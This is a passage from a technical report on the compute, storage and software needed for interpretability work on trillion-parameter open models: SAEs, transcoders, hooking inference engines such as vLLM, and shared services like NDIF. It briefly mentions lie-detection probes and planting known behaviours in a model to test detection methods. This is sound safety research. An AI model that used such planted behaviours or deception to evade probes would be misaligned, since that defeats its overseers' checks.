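Goodfire reached this speed partly because it didn't have to generate text while collecting activations. Inference engines process text in two modes. In prefill, the model processes many tokens of an existing text at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. In decode, it generates new text one token at a time, and the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory.

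Collecting activations requires only prefill. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are the same, apart from rounding, whether the model is generating the text or processing it afterward. Outside researchers who want to study a model's own reasoning can therefore buy transcripts through an ordinary text API, provided the seller runs the same version of the model, and rent GPUs only for prefill. Steering in the middle of an answer also requires decode, because it changes the tokens that follow.

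One way to reduce the storage is to train the SAE while the model runs and discard each activation after use. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, was trained this way because a token takes 2 bytes as text and 8 kilobytes as an activation. However, every new SAE then needs another run of the model. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained many SAEs for each part of Google's Gemma 2 models and found it cheaper to keep the activations on disk. They stored about 20 pebibytes, and training a single SAE required reading over a gibibyte per second.

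The other way is to store fewer activations and use each one several times. Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of distinct activations while keeping the length of training constant. In their longest runs on Llama-3.1-8B, an SAE with 16,000 features did about as well with 20 to 40 million distinct activations as with 1.28 billion, a 32- to 64-fold reduction. An SAE with 128,000 features needed 160 to 320 million, a reduction of only 4- to 8-fold.

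If the second result carried over to K2, one layer would need at most 3.5 TB of disk and about six node-hours. That is far from certain, because the largest model that Koriagin and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters, and repeating activations cannot add rare features missing from the sample.

### Training the second network

An SAE has an encoder matrix, which turns an activation into features, and a decoder matrix, which turns the features back into an activation. Ignoring a few small terms,

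$$\text{weights} = 2 \times \text{width} \times \text{features}.$$

Alibaba's Qwen team has published a set of SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, one for each of the model's 48 layers. Each SAE has 131,072 features, 64 for each of the 2,048 numbers in the residual stream, and about 537 million weights. Together they have about 26 billion weights, nearly as many as the model's 30.5 billion.

At K2's width of 7,168, an SAE with the same ratio of features to width has 458,752 features and 6.6 billion weights. Training it at 12 bytes per weight takes 79 GB of memory, which fills an H100 and leaves no room for activations. Two H100s would be enough, and K2 does not need to be loaded once its activations are saved to disk. A group could therefore rent large nodes for a few days to collect the activations, then train the SAE on its own small machines.

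Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has, and nobody knows how many a frontier model needs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, hypothesizes that models such as GPT-4 require very many. An SAE with about a million features for one layer of K2 has 15 billion weights.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, while running a model takes two. Training the 6.6-billion-weight SAE for one layer therefore takes about 60% as much arithmetic as running K2 to produce the activations. One run of K2 can produce activations for all 61 layers, but each layer needs its own SAE. Training all of them would take nearly 40 times as much arithmetic as the run, although software that skips inactive features can reduce this. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also identifies the repetition over dozens or hundreds of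 layers as a major part of the expense. Outside researchers studying a large model can realistically expect to cover one layer or a few, chosen in advance.

Transcoders are related to SAEs, but they predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation, so they describe what the MLP computes. They need two stored vectors per token instead of one. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each layer's features contribute to the outputs of all later layers. This makes it easier to trace a computation through the model, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. With 131,072 features in each of 61 layers, a cross-layer transcoder for K2 would have about 1.8 trillion weights, more than K2 itself. A separate transcoder for each layer, with the same number of features, would bring the total to 115 billion.

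In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and ordinary transcoders for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, but trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement of the project, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports a total of about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. The project had a company's budget, and its largest model has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as K3.

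### Why studying individual experts multiplies the work

K3 has about 82,000 routed experts across its layers, and with even routing each one receives only one token in 56.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained probes for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and programming languages, on every expert in every layer, using only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. They began with 5,000 tokens per concept. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, that leaves about 310 tokens per expert. In K3 it would leave about 90, and reaching 310 would take 17,500 tokens per concept. The probes are small, but there would be millions of them. Saving the hidden activations of all 16 chosen experts would also take about seven times as much space as saving the residual stream.

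A separate SAE for each expert would be worse still, since each would need its own weights and enough text to reach its expert. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, avoid this by training one SAE on the combined output of all the experts in a layer. That output is a sum of the experts' outputs $u_j$, weighted by the router's scores $g_j$. Because the encoder is linear up to its final selection step, the value of an active feature $i$ splits exactly into one part per expert:

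$$f_i = \sum_j g_j\, w_i \cdot u_j + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's row in the encoder and $b_i$ a constant. One SAE thus does the work of 128. In each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, over half of the features had exactly one expert whose average share of the contributions reached 20%. One expert mainly handled Java, for example, and another front-end web code. The method is still expensive. Each SAE had about a million features, and Zhuo and colleagues ran another 1.5 billion tokens through the model just to measure the experts' shares.

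Herbst and colleagues propose describing each expert as a whole, without SAEs. They argue that an expert has one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. If they are right, researchers can label experts directly from the texts that affect them most. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue instead that an expert serves a collection of unrelated narrow features, and they use SAE features to explain what the router sends it. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, their explanations predicted routing with about 65% higher accuracy than explanations based on token statistics. Labeling experts without SAEs saves compute, but the labels are misleading if experts do several unrelated jobs. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b are both small next to K3, so neither side has settled how experts behave in a model with 896 of them per layer.

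### Retraining the model

Some interpretability studies change the model's weights, for example to plant a known behaviour and test whether a method can find it. Retraining all the weights with Adam, at 12 bytes per parameter, takes 12 TB of memory for K2 and 34 TB for K3. With eight H200s per node, K2 needs 11 nodes for retraining, compared with one for running it, and K3 needs 30, compared with two. These figures exclude the intermediate values stored for the backward pass.

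Low-rank adaptation avoids most of the extra memory that full fine-tuning needs. It freezes the original weights and trains thin matrices alongside them. OmniLens uses the same idea for its translators. The researcher needs enough memory to run the model, plus a few gigabytes for the new parameters and memory for the backward pass. This method can plant many simple behaviours, but it doesn't help researchers study how ordinary training, which changes all the weights, shapes a model's internals.

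### Sharing finished SAEs

If one group trains an SAE and publishes it, others can use it without collecting the training activations again. In 2025, Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Because most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, Goodfire also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

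A researcher with a laptop can search these databases for a feature related to a behavior such as backtracking and judge whether the examples support the label. The SAE's decoder also gives each feature's direction in the model's activations. Multiplying that direction by the unembedding matrix, the only matrix needed from R1's files, shows which words the feature makes more likely.

To find out which features are active in a new transcript, however, the researcher needs R1's activations for it, which means running at least the layers up to the one the SAE was trained on. The offloading methods above make this possible on one GPU, but it is slow.

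Qwen has published the broadest set of SAEs, for its own models. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven models, with an SAE for every layer. The largest of these models has 35 billion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion in Qwen3.8. Other public suites cover models in the same size range. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists suites for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and the smaller Qwen models. R1 is therefore an exception. Researchers who rely on published SAEs avoid having to train their own, but they mostly study models they could have run anyway.

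Users of published SAEs also depend on the producer's choices. Qwen trained its SAEs on in-house data, so outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly. The team first removed unusually large activations, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the exact threshold is not public. Most of the SAEs are for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, but Qwen considers it reasonable in most cases to use them on the finished assistants. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues instead started from the base model's SAEs and trained them further on the assistant's own answers. A published SAE for K3 might save work on K3.1 Pro in the same way.

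A causal test requires changing a feature while the model runs, so a published SAE cannot replace the model. In its steering experiments with R1, Goodfire found two unexpected effects that no database of examples would have revealed. Steering failed at the very start of R1's reasoning and worked only after an opening phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". When Goodfire strengthened some features too far, R1 returned to its original behaviour before it became incoherent.

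Researchers who only record activations can choose the wrong place to intervene. When Pettyjohn and colleagues compared parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the MLP outputs showed the weakest signs of toxic language, yet changing them reduced toxicity the most.

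## Running interpretability code on models split across many GPUs

The hook that made Llama-3.1-8B continue with "lie" took six lines of code because the whole model ran on one GPU. PyTorch, the library behind most research code, computed the layers one after another. Each layer returned an array with one complete vector per token, so the hook only had to save the array or overwrite part of it.

When a model runs on 16 GPUs, the full array of activation vectors may not be on any one of them. Each GPU may hold part of every vector, the vectors for some layers, or the vectors for some tokens. The inference engines that make such models fast cause further problems because they process tokens from different requests together and skip steps at which a hook would normally run.

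### Where a complete vector exists

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices of every layer among the GPUs. In an MLP split eight ways, each GPU computes an eighth of the neurons and multiplies them by the matching part of the next matrix. The result has full width but is only one of eight terms in a sum,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_{r=1}^{8} W_r\, a_r,$$

where $a_r$ holds the neurons on GPU $r$ and $W_r$ is that GPU's part of the matrix. An operation called an all-reduce then adds the terms and gives every GPU the total, as Red Hat's *Distributed inference with vLLM* (2025) explains. After that, all eight GPUs have the same residual stream.

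When a layer is split across eight GPUs, a hook that runs before the all-reduce saves only one of the eight terms to be summed. In Kimi K2 that term would still be a vector of 7,168 numbers, the same length as the full sum, so the program would report no error, and a researcher could train a probe on it without noticing that the other seven terms were missing. A hook on the neurons saves only an eighth of them, and the researcher has to fetch the rest from the other GPUs and join the pieces in the right order.

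Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or node its own consecutive layers. vLLM's developers describe it as a solution for models too large for one node, since data moves only when one group of layers passes its output to the next. Each activation vector is complete, but it exists only where its layer runs. If K2 is split across four nodes, saving activations from all 61 layers means gathering data from all four. The logit lens also needs the unembedding matrix, which is normally stored with the last layers, so the researcher has to move either the matrix or the activations.

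Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and places different experts on different GPUs. The engine sends a token's vector to the GPUs that hold the experts selected for that token and combines their outputs. Engines often pair this with data parallelism, in which each GPU runs the attention step for its own share of the requests. vLLM's developers use both in their command for running DeepSeek V4-Pro on eight B200s, so a hook on the first GPU would save complete vectors for only about one request in eight.

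| Method | What each GPU holds | Where the complete residual stream exists |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every matrix | On every GPU, after the all-reduce |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | On the GPUs that run the layer in question |
| Expert and data parallelism | Some of the experts, and all of the attention weights | On the GPU that handles the request |

### How inference engines mix up and hide activations

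In ordinary research code, a batch is a grid with one row per prompt. Inference engines instead use continuous batching, which adds new requests as soon as old ones finish and puts the tokens of all current requests in one long list. Three requests with 5, 12 and 8 tokens become 25 vectors with no labels, and the next pass may contain different requests. Without the engine's own record of where each request begins, a researcher cannot match vectors to prompts, for example to compare true statements with false ones.

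Chunked prefill cuts long prompts into pieces so that a long prompt does not delay other requests. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript takes five passes, and a hook runs five times. Code that saves the last vector of each pass, on the assumption that it marks the end of the prompt, would also save four vectors from the middle. Goodfire ran into both problems in its work on Kimi K2 Thinking and had to sort the vectors back into separate texts before using them.

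Some activations never reach the GPU's memory. A kernel, a routine that runs on the GPU, normally writes its results to memory for the next kernel to read. Engines save time by fusing several steps into one kernel, which doesn't write the intermediate results to memory. For example, the usual fused attention kernels never store the attention scores, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one.

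Forcing a value into memory can also change what the model computes. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) placed hooks throughout a small Qwen model running on vLLM. Hooks in the MLP left the output bit-for-bit identical, but those on the attention queries and keys changed it slightly at 16-bit precision. They split a fused step in two, which added an extra rounding.

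The most confusing failure is a hook that appears to work but captures nothing, which can happen when the engine uses CUDA graphs. When a model generates text, each step involves so little arithmetic that sending instructions from the CPU to the GPU takes a noticeable share of the time. Engines therefore record the sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it for every new token. A hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so it runs while the engine records the graph but not during the replay. The researcher can turn recording off, which slows generation, or write the copying step as a GPU operation that becomes part of the graph. Goodfire avoided this tradeoff because it needed only prefill, and graphs mainly speed up generation.

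Even a hook that runs correctly can slow the engine badly if the GPU has to wait while data moves to the CPU's memory. Yu and colleagues tested an early version of vLLM Hook, an IBM plugin, with one request arriving per second. The median wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds, depending on the model, to 152–252 milliseconds. Their own system, DMI-Lib, makes the copy inside the graph and lets a separate process empty the buffer later. It slowed online serving by about 6% on average. But the speed of the connection between GPU and CPU still limits any software. When Yu and colleagues saved activations at 325 places, including the attention scores, DMI-Lib's overhead was between 575% and 726%.

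### Flexible tools and fast tools

Hugging Face's Transformers library avoids most of these problems by not using the optimizations. Its automatic placement puts whole layers on different GPUs, so a hook works much as it does on a single GPU. However, the GPUs mostly run one at a time, so with 16 GPUs and one batch, 15 are idle at any moment.

Two interpretability libraries make this kind of code easier to write. TransformerLens gives corresponding activations the same name in different models. According to its package page, *nnsight*, NNsight lets researchers read or overwrite a layer's output, or take a gradient with respect to it, in ordinary Python without registering hooks. It can also access values inside a layer's code and send the same program to a remote server. All six methods from the Chicago example are possible this way.

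Transformers is slower than vLLM even without hooks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measured 2.8 requests per second for a standard Transformers setup and 14.1 for vLLM, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one A100 GPU. Hooks add further delay. In tests on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, with seven hooks in every layer, Yu and colleagues found an average overhead of 47% for PyTorch hooks and 62% for NNsight, compared with plain Transformers. DMI-Lib averaged 3.6%.

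On a rented cluster, cost rises in proportion to running time. If an experiment on Kimi K3 took one hour with an inference engine and ran five times slower in Transformers, the bill at Hyperstack's spot rate would rise from $64 to $320. For a single test on a few prompts, the extra $256 is much cheaper than a week of a student's time spent on engine code. The slowdown matters more for an experiment that generates thousands of answers.

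The two routes have begun to overlap. vLLM can run a model from its Transformers code, and vLLM's *Supported Models* puts the expected performance loss at less than 5% compared with code written for vLLM. Researchers keep the layer structure they know from Transformers, but not its simple batches.

### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute released vLLM-Lens, a plugin for vLLM, in April 2026. Its package page, *vLLM-lens*, credits Alan Cooney with developing it. The plugin supports probes, steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It works with all the kinds of parallelism described above.

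A researcher sends an ordinary request with an extra setting, such as a list of layers to save or a vector to add. The plugin intercepts the request and, if the necessary hooks are not yet in place, installs them in vLLM's worker processes (normally one per GPU). It sends any steering vectors directly to these workers.

During each pass, the hook reads vLLM's record of which requests are in the batch and where each one's tokens start. In the example with 5, 12 and 8 tokens, the starting positions are 0, 5 and 17, so the second request's vectors are numbered 5 to 16. The hook saves or changes only those vectors for that request. One batch can therefore contain a request with steering, another with a probe and a third with neither. Researchers had often generated text in vLLM and then reloaded the model in Transformers to study its activations, and the plugin makes reloading unnecessary.

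Within a tensor-parallel group, the plugin saves activations from only one GPU, because the others hold identical copies after the all-reduce. A steering vector, however, has to be added on every GPU in the group. If only one GPU added it, that GPU's copy of the residual stream would no longer match the others, and the next layer would sum terms calculated from different inputs. The plugin moves the saved activations to CPU memory and compresses them there without loss.

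When the answer is ready, the plugin collects the activations from the workers. vLLM sometimes computes a few tokens past the end of the answer, so the plugin removes the activations for those tokens before returning the rest with the answer.

The developers of vLLM-Lens compared its speed with that of other tools on OPT-30B, a model Meta released in 2022. On a single GPU, each tool generated 1,000 completions of prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset while saving one layer's residual stream for every token. For the tools based on Transformers, the developers started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the batch size until the run fit in memory. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Transformers, 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, and 10.6 times faster than the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations.

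These figures probably favour vLLM-Lens, because its developers ran the comparison on Isambard, the British cluster where they had tuned it. The lead over NNsight has also shrunk. The comparison used NNsight 0.6.3, and in a provisional test of a newer version the developers found no difference on one GPU, though NNsight was 1.9 times slower on four. NNsight had reached version 0.8.4 by late November. The developers tested only one dense model, so the ratios may differ for mixture-of-experts models.

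A second benchmark used much larger models. The developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-play examples, using nodes with four H100s each.

| Model | Total parameters | Nodes | GPUs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 2 | 1:58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 1 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 billion | 5 | 20 | 5:43 |
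| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 16 | 4:26 |

For the three largest models, the layers were divided among the nodes, and each layer was split across the four GPUs in its node. This keeps the frequent all-reduce operations on the fast links inside a node. Excluding model loading time, the Kimi K2.5 run used about 1.2 GPU-hours, or $2.40 at Hyperstack's rate. The table has no figures for rival tools. NNsight's vLLM version ran out of memory on several nodes even with small models and just over 100 examples.

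The benchmark shows that an outside group with 16 ordinary GPUs can run probes on a trillion-parameter model in minutes, using software anyone can download. It measures speed and does not report how well the probes detected lies.

The main drawback of vLLM-Lens is its limited flexibility. It works only on the residual stream, so a researcher who wants the output of one expert or one attention head has to edit its source code. Probes and steering work within this limit. Using activation patching to replace whole residual-stream vectors is close to what the plugin already does, but gradient attribution needs a backward pass, which it does not provide.

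### Other tools built for speed

On 31 August 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, released interp-engine, the engine behind its own services. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) lists 34 standard places where the engine can read or change activations, with the same names in every supported model. The engine uses vLLM by default and has over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek V4-Flash, a 285-billion-parameter model in the same family as V4-Pro. In a demonstration of a single generation on V4-Flash, it was about seven times as fast. The 40-fold gain probably depends on running many requests at once, so a researcher who tests one prompt at a time should expect a gain closer to sevenfold.

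Neuronpedia checked interp-engine's activations on more than 50 models against those from Transformers and other interpretability tools, and found incorrect outputs in some of the other tools. This is a reason to distrust any single tool, since a misplaced hook returns numbers that look as plausible as the right ones.

IBM's vLLM Hook has changed a good deal since Yu and colleagues found it so slow. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a version from November that builds its operations into the CUDA graphs by default and, they say, slows generation only a little. It can save residual-stream vectors, save queries and keys, or steer the model. To get around fused attention, a researcher can save the queries and keys for a few chosen heads and recalculate the attention scores afterwards. Older-style hooks still work elsewhere in the model, but only with graph recording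 turned off.

vLLM also has a built-in way to export hidden states, which grew out of speculative decoding. In this technique a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, often from the large model's activations, and the large model checks the guesses. IBM's *vLLM.hook* reports that the built-in method gives numerically equivalent activations but requires loading a draft model, which leaves less memory for the key-value cache.

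*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a system for running the logit lens, built on DeepSpeed, another library for splitting models across GPUs. The system saves each layer's vectors while the model generates and applies the unembedding matrix only at the end. Saving one type of activation for 1,500 tokens across all 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes about 2 GB. The system generated 21 tokens per second from that model on four 48 GB workstation GPUs.

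The system's headline speed-up of 41 times was measured on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, against a baseline that reran the model for every layer it examined. Most of the gain comes from avoiding this repeated work, so researchers whose code already saves all layers in one run should see a much smaller speed-up. All five models tested were dense, so the system does not address the problem of experts being on different GPUs.

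### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

None of these projects' descriptions mentions Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. The tools may still work on them, and V4-Pro is the easier one to get working because it belongs to the same family as V4-Flash, which interp-engine supports. The vLLM commands for starting V4-Pro and V4-Flash are also nearly identical.

The residual stream has changed in both model families. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, points out that this is the only new component in K3 not meant to improve efficiency, and compares it with a similar change in DeepSeek V4. According to LMSYS (2026), each attention or expert step in V4's successor, V4.1, reads from and writes to four parallel residual streams, in proportions that depend on the token. A researcher has to decide which of the four to probe or steer, or whether to treat them as one vector four times as long. Interp-engine has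 hook points for such models.

K3 groups its layers into blocks. According to vLLM's developers, the input to each step is a weighted mixture of the current block's running sum and up to eight saved block results. "The residual stream after layer 40" could refer to the running sum or to the mixture that the next step receives. The choice affects steering because a vector added to the running sum reaches later blocks only as strongly as they weight that block's result. On supported hardware, a single fused kernel updates the sum, forms the mixture and normalizes it, so an ordinary hook cannot read or change values between these operations.

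With K3, a single GPU in a tensor-parallel group may not hold the residual data for every token. When vLLM combines tensor and expert parallelism in certain ways, it divides the tokens among the GPUs during prefill, and each GPU keeps the residual data only for its own share. A tool that reads a single GPU, as vLLM-Lens does, would then miss the data for most tokens at some points in each layer. Plain tensor parallelism avoids this but is slower.

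Support for running new models arrives much faster than support for studying them. Moonshot gave vLLM (2026) details of K3's architecture before releasing the weights, so vLLM could run the model on release day, 27 July. At first users needed a Docker image that bundled the required software, because some of it had not yet been released. A numbered version of vLLM with K3 support followed in August. The release-day plans covered fast generation, tool use and image input, but not access to activations.

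vLLM added support for DeepSeek V4 in a numbered release in April. Interp-engine, which supports V4-Flash among other models, came out four months later. Waiting has some benefit, because vLLM's late-May release still included fixes to V4's accuracy. Activations collected in the first weeks might therefore differ slightly from those the same code would produce now.

Plugins also need updating as the engine changes. In April 2026, NNsight's vLLM version worked only with vLLM 0.15.1, but V4 needed 0.20. By September, vLLM had reached 0.29. A small group that writes its own plugin for K3 has to maintain it or stay on an old version of vLLM that may not run the next model.

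### How much coding agents help

AI agents that write and test code already do part of this work. Lin built interp-engine with AI assistance under close human direction. NNsight's developers publish instruction files that teach Claude Code and Codex, two widely used agents, to use the library. According to the vLLM-Lens package page, adding a new hook should be easy for an agent. The package's developers found that this was fairly easy in practice, but that agents struggled to reason about vLLM's internals, which have little documentation.

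That experience dates from April 2026, and agents have improved since. Nobody has published a measurement of how many hours they save on this kind of code. Adding one more hook to a working plugin is a small, well-defined task, but adapting a plugin to K3's block structure is harder because someone has to decide which vector to call the residual stream before an agent can write code to capture it.

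Checking the result still requires access to the full model. An agent can test a hook on a small model with one GPU, but errors from splitting the model may appear only at full size. A slow, offloaded run does not split any layer across GPUs, so its activations for a few short prompts can serve as a reference. If the engine's activations differ from the reference by more than rounding can explain, the hook may be in the wrong place or may have saved another request's tokens.

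## Shared infrastructure: the National Deep Inference Fabric and public clusters

An interpretability experiment often needs a large model for only a few minutes. The lie-detection benchmark on Kimi K2.5 took under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs, not counting the time to load the model. A group that rents those GPUs for itself also pays for the time between experiments. If a computing centre kept one copy of K2.5 loaded and shared it among many groups, the same 16 GPUs could run over 300 experiments of that length a day.

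Companies that sell text APIs already share models this way. Sharing a model's internals is harder because each researcher wants to run different code in the middle of the computation. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a public service that lets researchers do this. A team at Northeastern University develops it with a grant from the U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF). According to NDIF, it runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* puts the grant at $9 million. When that article was published, the plan was to use DeltaAI, a newer machine at the same centre.

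### How a request travels

Researchers write experiments for NDIF with NNsight, the same library they can use on their own GPUs. To repeat the Chicago patching experiment on Llama 3.1 405B from a laptop, a researcher would first use NNsight to load a version of the model that has the names and shapes of all the layers but no weights. The researcher would then write a few lines of Python that specify which activation to save in the Toronto run and where to insert it in the Chicago run. Setting `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF instead of running it locally.

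Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NDIF around a description of the experiment that they call an intervention graph. They treat the model as a graph $C = (V, A, E)$, where $V$ contains the values it computes, $A$ the operations that compute them, and $E$ the connections between the two. The experiment is a second, much smaller graph with its own values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two sets of connections join it to the model:

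$$\text{getters} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \text{setters} \subseteq V' \times A.$$

A getter carries a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations, and a setter carries the result back to one of the model's operations. Steering a model at layer 40 requires a getter for the residual stream after that layer, an addition, and a setter that passes the sum to layer 41, while a probe needs only a getter. The graph that combines the model's operations with the researcher's must not contain a loop, so a value read at layer 60 cannot change layer 20 in the same run.

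Because the graph is separate from the model, NNsight can check part of it before anything reaches a GPU. It can run the experiment on the laptop with "fake" arrays, which have a shape and a number format but no contents. This catches mistakes such as adding a vector of the wrong length, but not a poor choice of layer.

In the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight then writes the graph as a text file and sends it to NDIF's front-end server. The server forwards it to the first of the processes running the model, and that process passes it to the others. Llama 3.1 405B uses tensor parallelism, so each process holds only a slice of the weights, but every process receives the whole graph and carries out its operations at the right points in the run. The first process gathers the results and stores them. The laptop receives a message that they are ready and downloads them.

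The server returns only the values that the researcher marks with `.save()`, so download time depends on what they save. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B is 16,384 numbers wide, so one vector takes 33 kilobytes at two bytes per number. For 1,000 statements of 30 tokens each, saving the last token's vector at one layer produces 33 MB, which downloads in about half a second at 60 MB per second. Saving every token's vector at all 126 layers produces 124 GB, which takes 34 minutes. A researcher who needs only the gap between the scores for TRUE and FALSE can calculate it on the server and download one number per run.

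According to NNsight's 2026 guide, the library has changed since the paper and now copies the researcher's code out of the program, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code requests a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it, so ordinary Python such as an `if` statement works on the actual values. The code must request layers in the order the model runs them, since a request for layer 2 after layer 5 comes too late. Another common mistake, which applies only to remote runs, is to create a list on the laptop before the experiment and expect the code to fill it. The list stays empty because the code fills a copy at NDIF.

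Each request waits in a queue for its model. Patching experiments consist of many short runs, so these waits could add up. If each request waited two seconds, a thousand patches sent one at a time would spend over half an hour in the queue. NNsight's sessions avoid this by combining many runs into one request that waits once. A later run in the session can also use activations from an earlier one without sending them to the user's laptop and back.

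### Keeping users apart

If two researchers use the same copy of a model, one researcher's steering vector must not affect the other's results. NDIF is designed so that an intervention lasts only while its request runs and leaves the original model unchanged. Users work with copies of the model's weights rather than the originals. NDIF also relies on Hugging Face to control who may use which model. Before sending a request, a researcher has to download a version of the model without its weights from Hugging Face, so anyone a developer has refused access there cannot use the model on NDIF either.

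Anthropic built an earlier system, Garçon, for its own staff. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it lets researchers inspect and change large models on a remote cluster by running arbitrary code inside the model's process. Such code could read another user's data or crash the process, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model. Ten people studying a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need 8.1 TB of GPU memory for the weights, compared with 810 GB if they could share one copy. A large AI company can afford the extra GPUs more easily than a university can.

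NNsight differed most clearly from Garçon when it sent a graph of known operations. The newer version sends Python code instead, so NDIF has to restrict what that code can do on the server. The paper's argument that sharing is safe depends on the graph and does not cover the newer version.

Petals, by contrast, leaves the experiment on the researcher's own machine. It is a peer-to-peer network in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers and pass activations to one another. Researchers can host the layers they want to change and rely on volunteers for the rest. Nobody has to run strangers' code, but activations must cross the internet several times in each run.

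| System | Who provides the GPUs | Where the experiment's code runs | Do users share a loaded model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | A public supercomputing centre | Next to the model | Yes |
| Garçon | Anthropic, for its own staff | Inside the model's process | No |
| Petals | Volunteers | On the researcher's machine | Yes |
| Time on a cluster | A public supercomputing centre | Wherever the researcher chooses | Usually not |

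In principle, a network like Petals could run even Kimi K3. Each layer of the model takes about 17 GB, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card, so some 93 volunteers could hold the model between them. But each new token would have to pass through all 93 machines in turn. At 50 milliseconds per transfer, that would take nearly five seconds per token, which is slower than running the model on two H100s and reading the chosen experts from a disk. A researcher using the network would also have to trust that every volunteer's machine returned the right numbers.

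### How much time sharing saves

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with exclusive use of a cluster node. They used Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and measured how long it took to prepare the model and to run activation patching on one batch of 32 examples. The examples came from a standard test in which the model must identify which of two people a sentence refers to.

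Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on the exclusive node, but was negligible on NDIF because the model was already in memory. Sending the patching experiment over the network added roughly the same delay for every model. In this setup, NDIF saved time for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

In a separate test of a short experiment on a node with four H100s, NNsight took 6.0 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 seconds to run the patching, so loading took about 95% of the time. At the same rate per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter Llama would take about five minutes to load. The other libraries tested ran the patching about as fast, but TransformerLens took more than three times as long to load the model.

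The largest OPT model tested is far smaller than the largest open-weight models. It takes up 132 GB at 16 bits and fits on two H100s, while Llama 3.1 405B has six times as many parameters and Kimi K3 has 42 times as many. The time saved on loading should grow with model size, but this is an extrapolation. The OPT models are also dense, and the comparisons exclude time spent waiting behind other users' requests, which could easily outweigh a few seconds saved.

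The saving also depends on how many experiments a researcher runs each time they load the model. A researcher who has a node for the day loads the model once and then runs dozens of experiments on it, while a researcher on NDIF waits on the network for each one. NDIF may therefore be slower over a full day for someone who already has enough GPUs. It mainly helps people who have no node that can hold the model.

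In the comparison with Petals, both systems ran on a single server with one 48 GB GPU, connected to the user at about 60 MB per second. They were about equally fast at ordinary inference. NDIF was much faster at patching because it changed the activations on the server and returned only the result, whereas Petals had to send them to the user's machine and back. For Llama 3.1 405B, a batch of 32 prompts with 15 tokens each would require moving 16 MB in each direction, which would take about half a second per patch at that bandwidth. Petals would probably be slower in a real network of volunteers, where the activations would also have to travel between the machines that hold different layers.

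### What fits on NDIF's hardware

A June 2026 copy of NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40s each. NDIF's *The Fabric* lists the same two GPU types but gives no quantities. An A40 has 48 GB of memory, so each A40 node has 192 GB and the six together have 1,152 GB. The H200 node alone has 1,128 GB.

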